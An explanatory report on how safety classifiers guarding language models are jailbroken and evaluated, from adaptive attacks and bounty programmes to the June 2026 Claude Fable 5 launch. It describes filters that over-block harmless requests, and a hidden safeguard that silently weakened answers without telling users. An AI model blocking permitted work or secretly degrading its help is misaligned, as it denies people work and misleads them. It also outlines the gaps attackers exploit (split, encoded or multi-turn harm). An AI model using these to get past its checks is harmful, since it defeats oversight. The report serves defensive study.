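Alotaibi and Ahmed trained an activation probe on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. After an automated search reworded those requests to evade it, the probe blocked none of them. Another of their filters, which flags improbable text, blocked all 100 prompts from an attack that adds an unnatural string to each request, but none of the 100 prompts that a search composed from fluent sentences.

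In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions got past twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Commercial models show the same pattern at lower rates. *A red team study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked. The strongest adaptive search drew harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests and from Claude Fable 5 on at most 6.1%. These rates don't separate the models' own refusals from blocks by a filter.

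An attacker learns faster if the defence reveals more. Anyone can download an open guard model, practise on it in private and see its exact scores. A company's own filter normally reveals only whether it blocked something. But when many users share a configuration, an attacker can practise from any ordinary account, because the same filter protects everyone else.

### Anthropic's public tests in 2025

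Before releasing its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one strategy that produced detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. Anthropic counted participants as active if they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers.

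The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation for general use. Almost any filter will withstand an attack if its threshold is strict enough, so the result was little evidence that a version ordinary users could tolerate would do the same.

The public demonstration in February 2025 tested a more practical version and ended with one universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged a second jailbreak borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of one answer supplied in advance. In total, 13,960 people made more than 800,000 chats, and the 339 who got past at least one question made more than 300,000 of them. The universal jailbreak took more than 10,000 hours of collective effort counting everyone, or about 3,700 counting only those 339.

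The demonstration was easier than a real attack in one important way, because participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. The demonstration was harder in other ways, since it lasted only a week and Anthropic did not announce cash prizes until the third day.

### Four versions of the same defence

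Cunningham and colleagues used similar bounty programmes to compare four designs: the older pair of classifiers, the exchange classifier, the two-stage cascade, and the production design with a probe. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

To score the answers, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer each question. Language models turned those answers into a checklist of important details and judged how many of them appeared in each answer an attacker obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. The researchers called a bypass "high-risk" if its answers passed on more than five of the eight questions. A high score shows that an answer is detailed, but does not establish that its instructions would work.

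| System | Queries | High-risk bypasses | Queries per high-risk bypass | Bypasses that passed on all eight | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production design | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

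All three newer systems refused a smaller share of live traffic than the older pair, so they did not achieve this by blocking more. The older pair in this comparison is a later implementation, which refused far less than the original's 0.38%. Bypasses that passed on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find for the older pair, by the participants' own estimates, and 100 hours for the exchange classifier. The single high-risk bypass of the production design took 30 of the roughly 1,736 hours that participants spent on that system.

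With so few successes, chance could explain much of the ranking. At the older pair's rate, the 198,000 queries against the production design would have produced three or four high-risk bypasses, but participants found one. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the production design would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is better for the newer systems as a group, which had 8 high-risk bypasses in 993,000 queries. If they were only as strong as the older pair, a result at least this good would occur about 4.5% of the time. Both calculations treat queries as independent, but one person may send thousands while developing a single attack, so the true uncertainty is larger.

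The tests also differed in ways unrelated to the filters. The base model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little, because earlier work had found that the classifiers largely determine how well the system resists attack. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants sample questions with the scoring checklists. The higher reward and added information should have helped attackers, which makes the later results somewhat more impressive, but the new questions may have made the task harder or easier.

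Bounty results also depend on who takes part. No participant found a single bypass that worked against the cascade on all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testing found no universal jailbreak for the production design, but it used about a third as many queries as the cascade's testing did, so this result is weaker evidence that none exists.

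Even a successful bypass may produce poor answers, because the base model has to work with disguised text. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, where guessing would score 25%, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks that had worked against the older classifiers, it scored 32.3% and 49%. Defenders can no longer rely on this loss of accuracy. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes an automated attack that evaded deployed classifiers on three Claude models at least 92% of the time and reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%.

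### What government testers found

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have tested several versions of the classifiers. They had much more help than a member of the public would. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them models with and without safeguards, internal documents about the design and its known weaknesses, and direct access to the classifiers' scores.

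The testers found weaknesses both before and after release. Injected text could cause early classifiers to miss harmful content, a flaw Anthropic patched. One universal jailbreak disguised entire exchanges so effectively that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching against that attack. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

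In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that relies only on whether the filter blocked each input. The attack found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and for the input classifier that OpenAI used with GPT-5. It took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and cost a few hundred dollars each time. With these jailbreaks, the guarded models' answers to difficult biological questions not used in the search contained most of the details on AISI's checklists, with some extra prompting in Anthropic's case.

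Those prices exclude the skilled labour. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. At least in OpenAI's case, AISI also used accounts exempt from bans, while repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop such a search, because an attacker can rerun the method on the improved version. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Both companies have added measures against this particular attack.

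Specialists have since broken newer safeguards quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. AISI also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

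Bounty hunters had less success with Fable 5. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that in about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak and two that worked only for particular, fairly simple tasks. A private bounty programme with 2,000 submissions found none. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1.

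These findings are consistent with each other, because a filter can be stronger than its competitors and withstand a large crowd of attackers, yet still be broken in less than a day by a few professionals. A bounty programme that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a filter would withstand attackers as skilled as AISI.

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes developers' progress against jailbreaks to deliberate investment in separate classifiers and extra training. More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak.

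### Four gaps and their repairs

Most of the bypasses that testers have documented use one of four gaps in what a filter can recognise.

- Harm spread over pieces. An exchange classifier can often catch this once the model starts to answer, because the pieces tend to come together at that point.
- Meaning changed by encoding or substitution. Developers respond by training on disguised examples and by judging each answer together with its prompt.
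- Harm built up over turns. Each message is acceptable, but the conversation as a whole is not. The filter has to score the full conversation, and an operator needs stateful monitoring if the attacker divides the work between sessions.
- Content the filter never reads. Material may enter through a route that no filter covers, or a software fault may disconnect the filter from the text. The repair is to cover every route and test the complete installed system, since Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software could themselves act as jailbreaks.

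Training can narrow the gap for disguised text, but the other three also require the operator to change what the filter receives.

### Do stacked safeguards fail together?

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure how often safeguards fail together when the attacker adapts. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B: two filters that check surface features of the text, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two activation probes, an added instruction that encourages refusal, and a voting procedure that runs several slightly altered copies of each prompt. They tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, adapting the attacks to whichever safeguard was in place.

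Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that earlier advice about stacking had confused three quantities:

- Shared vulnerability is the extent to which the same harmful *requests* get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a new prompt for each one.
- Shared failure is the extent to which two safeguards miss the same *prompt*. The stacking formula needs this correlation.
- Stack failure is how often an attacker gets past all the safeguards running together.

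An operator cannot infer shared failure from shared vulnerability, or the reverse. For example, two safeguards may both fail on the same request, but to different prompts, each of which the other would have caught. Their shared vulnerability would then be high and their shared failure low.

#### Shared vulnerability

Any two safeguards can appear to fail together because some requests are harder than others. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on the model with no safeguard. Successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. The correlation between two safeguards' failures would have to exceed that figure to be evidence about the safeguards themselves.

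Of the 21 pairs formed by the seven safeguards, the 15 without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Five of these exceeded the control, which compared two runs of one attack, but by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind the control differed by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore could not show that any of these 15 pairs failed together more or less than the control.

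The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11, far below the control. These low correlations are not good evidence of diversity, because the guard let so few attacks through that its results hardly varied.

A correlation near 0.6 is still far from independence, but most of it came from differences between the requests. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unguarded model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

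#### Shared failure

To measure shared failure, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. One surface filter and one probe blocked none of them, so their failures had a correlation of 1 with each other and with those of the unguarded model. This correlation meant only that neither safeguard had any effect. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unguarded model in any such comparison. Without it, an operator might conclude that two filters share a subtle weakness when in fact their thresholds are too high for either to act.

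#### Stack failure

The seven safeguards let through 2.3% of attempts when attacked as a complete system. The guard model alone let through 3.0%, and the difference is too small to show that the other six safeguards contributed anything.

Without the guard, the remaining six safeguards together let through 57% of requests. The best of them alone let through 65%, so stacking helped. But counting only the requests that got past every safeguard in separate tests gave an expected rate of 47%, so more than half of the expected improvement disappeared when the attacker faced the assembled stack. In four pairs that the researchers also tested, the combination was no better than its stronger member.

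Refusals of harmless requests rose sharply. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. When the researchers tested each safeguard separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

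#### A second kind of attack

After the first attack, which assembled prompts from a fixed stock of sentences, the guard model looked like the only safeguard worth keeping. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts after reading the replies. This attack evaluated about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts as the first.

| Safeguard | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded |
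|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Voting procedure | 65% | 19% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The second attack rewrote requests into forms that the guard accepted as harmless. It succeeded about six times as often as the first attack against the guard, but was much weaker against everything else. With no safeguard it succeeded 22% of the time, and the guard lowered that rate only a little. Of the seven safeguards, the instruction that encourages refusal was the most effective against the second attack, though it was useless against the first. An operator who tested with only one attack would have kept a different safeguard depending on which attack they used.

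Language models graded the attacks, and one researcher checked 618 of the harder answers by hand. Using the human labels instead lowered the control slightly, to 0.59, and didn't change the conclusion about pairs. On a second base model, Llama 2, attacks succeeded too rarely to compare pairs usefully. The six-member stack without the guard again did worse than separate tests had predicted, letting through 6.3% instead of 1.3%.

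The study covers only single-message jailbreaks, and both base models are small and date from 2023, so its percentages don't carry over to current commercial systems. Its methodological lesson probably still applies wherever an operator stacks filters, because an attacker there faces the whole system.

### Rules and model judges for agents

Alotaibi and Ahmed's result doesn't show whether less similar safeguards would fail more independently. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested five checks on agents' actions, such as deleting a file or changing access rights. One check was a set of 174 fixed pattern rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them all on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which they should have blocked.

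The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the roughly 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here *P* is the share of dangerous actions that every check misses, and *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The result is 2 for two independent checks, and 1 for two checks that have equal miss rates and always miss the same actions. The two judges above are equivalent to ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers, while the rules and the judge are equivalent to about 2.1.

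The pattern held across the pooled data. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules with any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. A judge from another vendor did little better, since its pairs with the other judges were in or near the same range as the other pairs. Across the four panels of three judges, adding the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that a panel had missed, and adding the fourth judge caught 22.

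A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it would add to other checks. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by 20%, but the three-judge panels gained nothing from them because the judges already caught nearly all of those cases. Miss rates also depended on how referrals to a human reviewer were counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. The higher figure applies to an operator with no reviewer.

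Yang's more encouraging numbers need a large qualification because nobody was adapting to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection from a field they had not been written for. On another team's collection, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang also tested formally for independence and could not establish it, so Yang can report only that the study detected no correlation between rules and judges.

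Taken with Alotaibi and Ahmed's results, this gives an operator a reason to combine checks that work in different ways rather than several language models with similar instructions. It does not justify multiplying the checks' miss rates to predict how they will perform together under attack.

### Is a filter a security boundary?

In computer security, a boundary is a barrier that, under stated assumptions, holds against anything an attacker tries. Simon Willison and other critics argue that a filter that usually works is not a boundary, because an attacker will search for the cases in which it fails. Nasr and colleagues similarly do not regard a defence as truly secure if an attacker can overcome it by running a cluster of ordinary graphics processors for a day.

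Defenders mostly accept that filters fall short of this standard, but say their own aim is different. Anthropic expected from the start that some jailbreaks would get through, but argued that finding them would take far more effort, and recommended using other defences alongside the classifiers. CNAS considers every model vulnerable in principle, because a classifier learns only an approximate line between harmful and harmless text, but thinks developers can make attacks much harder. UK AISI notes that Constitutional Classifiers are meant to resist people with less skill, less time and fewer queries than its own team.

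The critics' claim depends on whether a determined attacker gets through at all, and the evidence strongly supports them. Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defences they examined, the probe on Vicuna went from catching 89% of harmful requests to catching none, and AISI found jailbreaks for two of the best-defended commercial systems. High recall on a fixed test set does not rebut these results. Many hours without a successful attack do not rebut them either, because Constitutional Classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of human attack before AISI's automated method beat them.

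The defenders' claim depends on how much effort each successful attack takes, measured here in queries and hours. Cunningham and colleagues' rise from 53,000 to 198,000 queries per high-risk bypass supports the claim weakly, because there were few bypasses. AISI's 660,000 queries support it more strongly if the operator acts on what it detects. If the filter had flagged half of those queries and the operator had closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would have needed about 3,300 accounts. Without such enforcement, an attacker who already had the method could have run the same search for a few hundred dollars.

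Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different attacks in mind. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs many detailed answers, and has to ask for them through accounts that the operator can watch. Making each answer harder to get and closing those accounts may stop many such people. Prompt injection gives the operator fewer chances to stop the attacker, who can practise on their own account and then plant the finished text where a stranger's assistant will read it. One success may expose that person's files, and the victim's account shows no history of failed attempts. The critics are therefore right about agents with access to private data, and David C's advice to rely on ordinary software limits applies there.

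The argument that a filter deters attackers by making bypasses hard to find is even weaker when many users share the filter. The one high-risk bypass of the production design took 30 hours to find, but if 1,000 people copied it before the filter was repaired, the effort would average less than two minutes each. None of these tests measured how many people copy a bypass or how long it keeps working.

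## One filter for millions of users: Claude Fable 5 from June 2026

Tests with attackers show how much effort a bypass takes, but not how a filter affects people who never try to bypass it. The fullest public record of those effects comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with one broad set of filters. Harmless users triggered the filters within a day, and Anthropic made a hidden safeguard visible after researchers objected. Then one reported bypass led to every user losing access to the model for almost three weeks.

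### The launch

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters removed, to a small number of vetted organisations that defend important software, and released Fable 5 to the public with new classifiers. Anthropic explained in its launch announcement that a model this good at finding and exploiting software flaws could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, and that the same question can help a defender or an attacker.

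The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, the large-scale extraction of a model's abilities to train a competing one. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the app notified the user. Developers using the programming interface (API) got a refusal with a reason instead, unless they had set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models.

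The biology filter was especially broad. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, so it now sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. One test in particular worried the company. Without any training for the task, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. This skill could help researchers who use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

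The cybersecurity filter was a cascade of a probe and a classifier, like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It blocked plainly offensive work and also dual-use work, which could serve attack or defence. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average.

Anthropic chose strict settings because the alternative was to hold the model back until the filters were more precise. Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for false positives and for attacks spread over many requests.

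### Harmless requests that the filters caught

On June 10 a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to Opus 4.8. By the next day the same question got a normal answer, according to the newsletter's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 refused to answer "Hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Reece (2026) quotes the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo complaining that the filters often blocked even medical questions. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a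 little too trigger-happy for launch".

A greeting contains no biology, so something else in the conversation probably triggered the flag on Famulare's session. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for a later model with similar filters, says that the checks cover everything the model processes, including stored memory, files, search results and material from connected services. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback. If Fable 5's filters worked the same way, a disease modeller's stored notes could have made every new conversation look like a request about biology.

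Other people hardly noticed the filters. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, reports hitting them only when asking Fable 5 about its own system card. The review accepts the trade-off because the practical alternative was to use Opus all the time, but it urges Anthropic to cut the rate to 1% and then to 0.1%. Both experiences are compatible with an average rate below 5%.

These reports don't measure the false positive rate, because people post surprising refusals and rarely post ordinary answers. The Register asked Anthropic for numbers and got no immediate response. The Register put the number of users worldwide at 18 to 30 million. If only 1.8 million people held one Fable session a day and the filters interrupted 5% of sessions, 90,000 sessions would be interrupted daily. That would be more than enough to produce many examples on social media, even if the filters were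 working as planned.

### Effects on independent benchmarking

Outside testers produced better numbers by running fixed lists of questions and counting the fallbacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects their results. Each tester had to decide whether to score Fable 5 alone or the whole product, including answers from Opus 4.8.

Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on and with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when the fallback was on, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered nearly 38% of the questions. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an operator who looked only at the index would have missed the effect on science. Vals AI reported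 a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

Artificial Analysis, which tested the model before its release, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. It scored the combined output of the two models, which ranked first. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, Fable 5's safeguards refused about 35% of the tasks, and the system sometimes changed models partway through. Tasks that Fable 5 handled alone had a pass rate of 22.8%, compared with 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards diverted. The difference is a poor measure of how much the filters lower performance, because the diverted tasks were on different subjects and may have been harder.

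Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers who used it had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored its private questions under the 30-day retention rule.

A score for a filtered model also goes out of date quickly, because the company can change the filter without changing the model. The testers' fallback rates were higher than Anthropic's 5% at least partly because benchmarks contain far more advanced science and technical work than ordinary sessions do. The testers' rates are probably the better guide for a research laboratory whose work resembles a benchmark.

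### A safeguard that users could not see

The system card published on June 9 also described a safeguard against others developing frontier language models. It covered work such as building the infrastructure to train large models or designing specialised chips. Willison (2026) reproduces the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and nobody would tell the user.

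Anthropic listed three methods. It could alter the prompt before the model processed it, use steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or use a version of the model with a small part of its parameters retrained. These methods change the base model's answer, whereas the other safeguards either let a request through or send it elsewhere.

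The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could be heavily affected. If all the affected requests came from organisations that produced 0.1% of traffic, 30% of their requests would have got a weakened answer, or 3% if they were large customers that produced 1% of traffic.

Anthropic gave two reasons. It was concerned about speeding up AI development, especially by developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, and its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

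Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the visible filters frustrating but consistent and within Anthropic's rights. But he considered a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier with a fallback here too, and wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work. According to Understanding AI, other critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for AI research in the public interest.

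In remarks that Goldman quotes, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, argued that "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that companies use AI safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, pointed to people who use machine learning to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

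Anthropic reversed the decision on June 10, one day after the release. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, with a reason given to developers using the API. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. The change also left Howard's objection unanswered, because the restriction remained. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company defended the restriction partly on national security grounds, saying that the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

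### Why a visible filter catches more harmless work

Anthropic hid the safeguard for a technical reason. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs, the company's account for developers on X, explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against people probing it. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

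The evidence on adaptive attacks supports the first half of this argument. UK AISI's automated search required only a signal of whether the filter had blocked each input, and a visible fallback gives attackers that signal. If the filter blocks only forbidden requests, an attacker who finds the limit of what it blocks is already close to the goal. The operator can respond by also blocking similar requests, but this catches more harmless ones. Silently weakening answers gives the attacker a less certain signal, since a bad answer may have another cause, though a patient attacker could compare it with answers from other models.

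But harmless users need the same signal. A chip designer who gets poor advice from a silently weakened model can't tell whether the model made a mistake or a safeguard intervened, so they have no reason to report an error. People outside Anthropic would then have struggled to check its expectation of very few false positives. With a visible fallback, users can report mistakes, and Anthropic uses these reports to tune its classifiers.

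### One bypass and the loss of access for everyone

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5's public release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

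The June 12 order required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

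Anthropic judged the bypass minor. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If this is right, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. Anthropic was assessing a finding against its own product, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison with the other models.

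Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sent those requests to Opus 4.8. In the few remaining cases, Anthropic expected the model to give too little detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure measures recall on one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would perform against an adaptive attack.

The repair also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement included no figure for the increase. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, an article on the trade site it-daily.net, describes complaints from users on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters blocked many software development tasks.

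When users share a configuration, a repair spreads both its benefits and its drawbacks among them. One research team found the bypass, and one new classifier closed it for every user at once. The classifier also caused some programmers' debugging sessions to fall back to Opus 4.8, though these programmers had nothing to do with the bypass and many of them presumably had no use for the protection.

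### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger even on requests that it knows are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. It calls the extra range of requests blocked this way the "safety margin". For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than for any earlier model.

An example with invented scores shows how this helps. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 1, and the requests the operator wants to stop score 0.8 or more. With a threshold of 0.8, an attacker whose request scores 0.85 needs a disguise that lowers the score by more than 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the disguise has to lower it by more than 0.35. But the filter then also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8, even when no one is attacking.

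The margin also changes what a successful jailbreak is worth. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how far they reach:

- A minor jailbreak unblocks requests inside the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but none of the core harmful behaviour.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

On June 30, Anthropic wrote that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor. That is hard to reconcile with the jailbreak that UK AISI had developed around the launch. According to the system card, this jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but did not reliably get it to complete the whole task. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness by June 30, or may have considered the results no more useful than what weaker models produce.

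A large margin makes more sense for Fable 5 than for a filter that refuses outright. A filter should act at lower odds of harm when a false alarm is less harmful or a miss is more harmful. Both conditions apply to Fable 5, because after a false alarm the fallback still gives the user an answer from another good model, and a miss is more dangerous when the model is skilled at hacking. API users who had not set up a fallback, however, got a refusal when the filter flagged their prompts.

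### Four criteria for rating a jailbreak

The dispute over the Amazon report showed that companies and governments had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow.
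- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skilled work and how few retries an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a real attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone can obtain the technique, from one that requires specialist knowledge to one that is already widely known online.

The Amazon technique would score very low on capability gain, judging by Anthropic's tests. Anthropic did not publish scores for it on the other three criteria or give a rule for combining the four. A technique that offers little gain but is widely available online could therefore rank above or below a powerful one that only a few specialists know.

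Discoverability matters most for a shared filter because it determines how many users can exploit the same bypass. It can change within hours if someone posts the technique, while the capability gained from the bypass stays the same, so an early rating would need frequent revision. Anthropic announced a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. For jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promised to begin deploying a preliminary fix as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

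Whatever criteria the scale uses, a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has a commercial interest in low scores, especially after a rating dispute has taken its product off the market. Outsiders can check the capability gain by trying the same task on other models, but they need the technique to check ease and breadth, and developers have good reason to keep it private. Anthropic's offer to notify government partners of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes would give at least some outsiders that access.

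### The August biology update

The broad biology filter stayed in place for two months, until Anthropic released an update on August 7. In the company's own testing across its products, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users.

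The repair followed the method Anthropic had used for its first Constitutional Classifiers. The team rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. The team then verified that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. Users could ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical tasks.

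Unless the update let many harmful requests through, the 85% figure means that about 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard. Some of the remaining 15 were probably harmless too. Fable 5 still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

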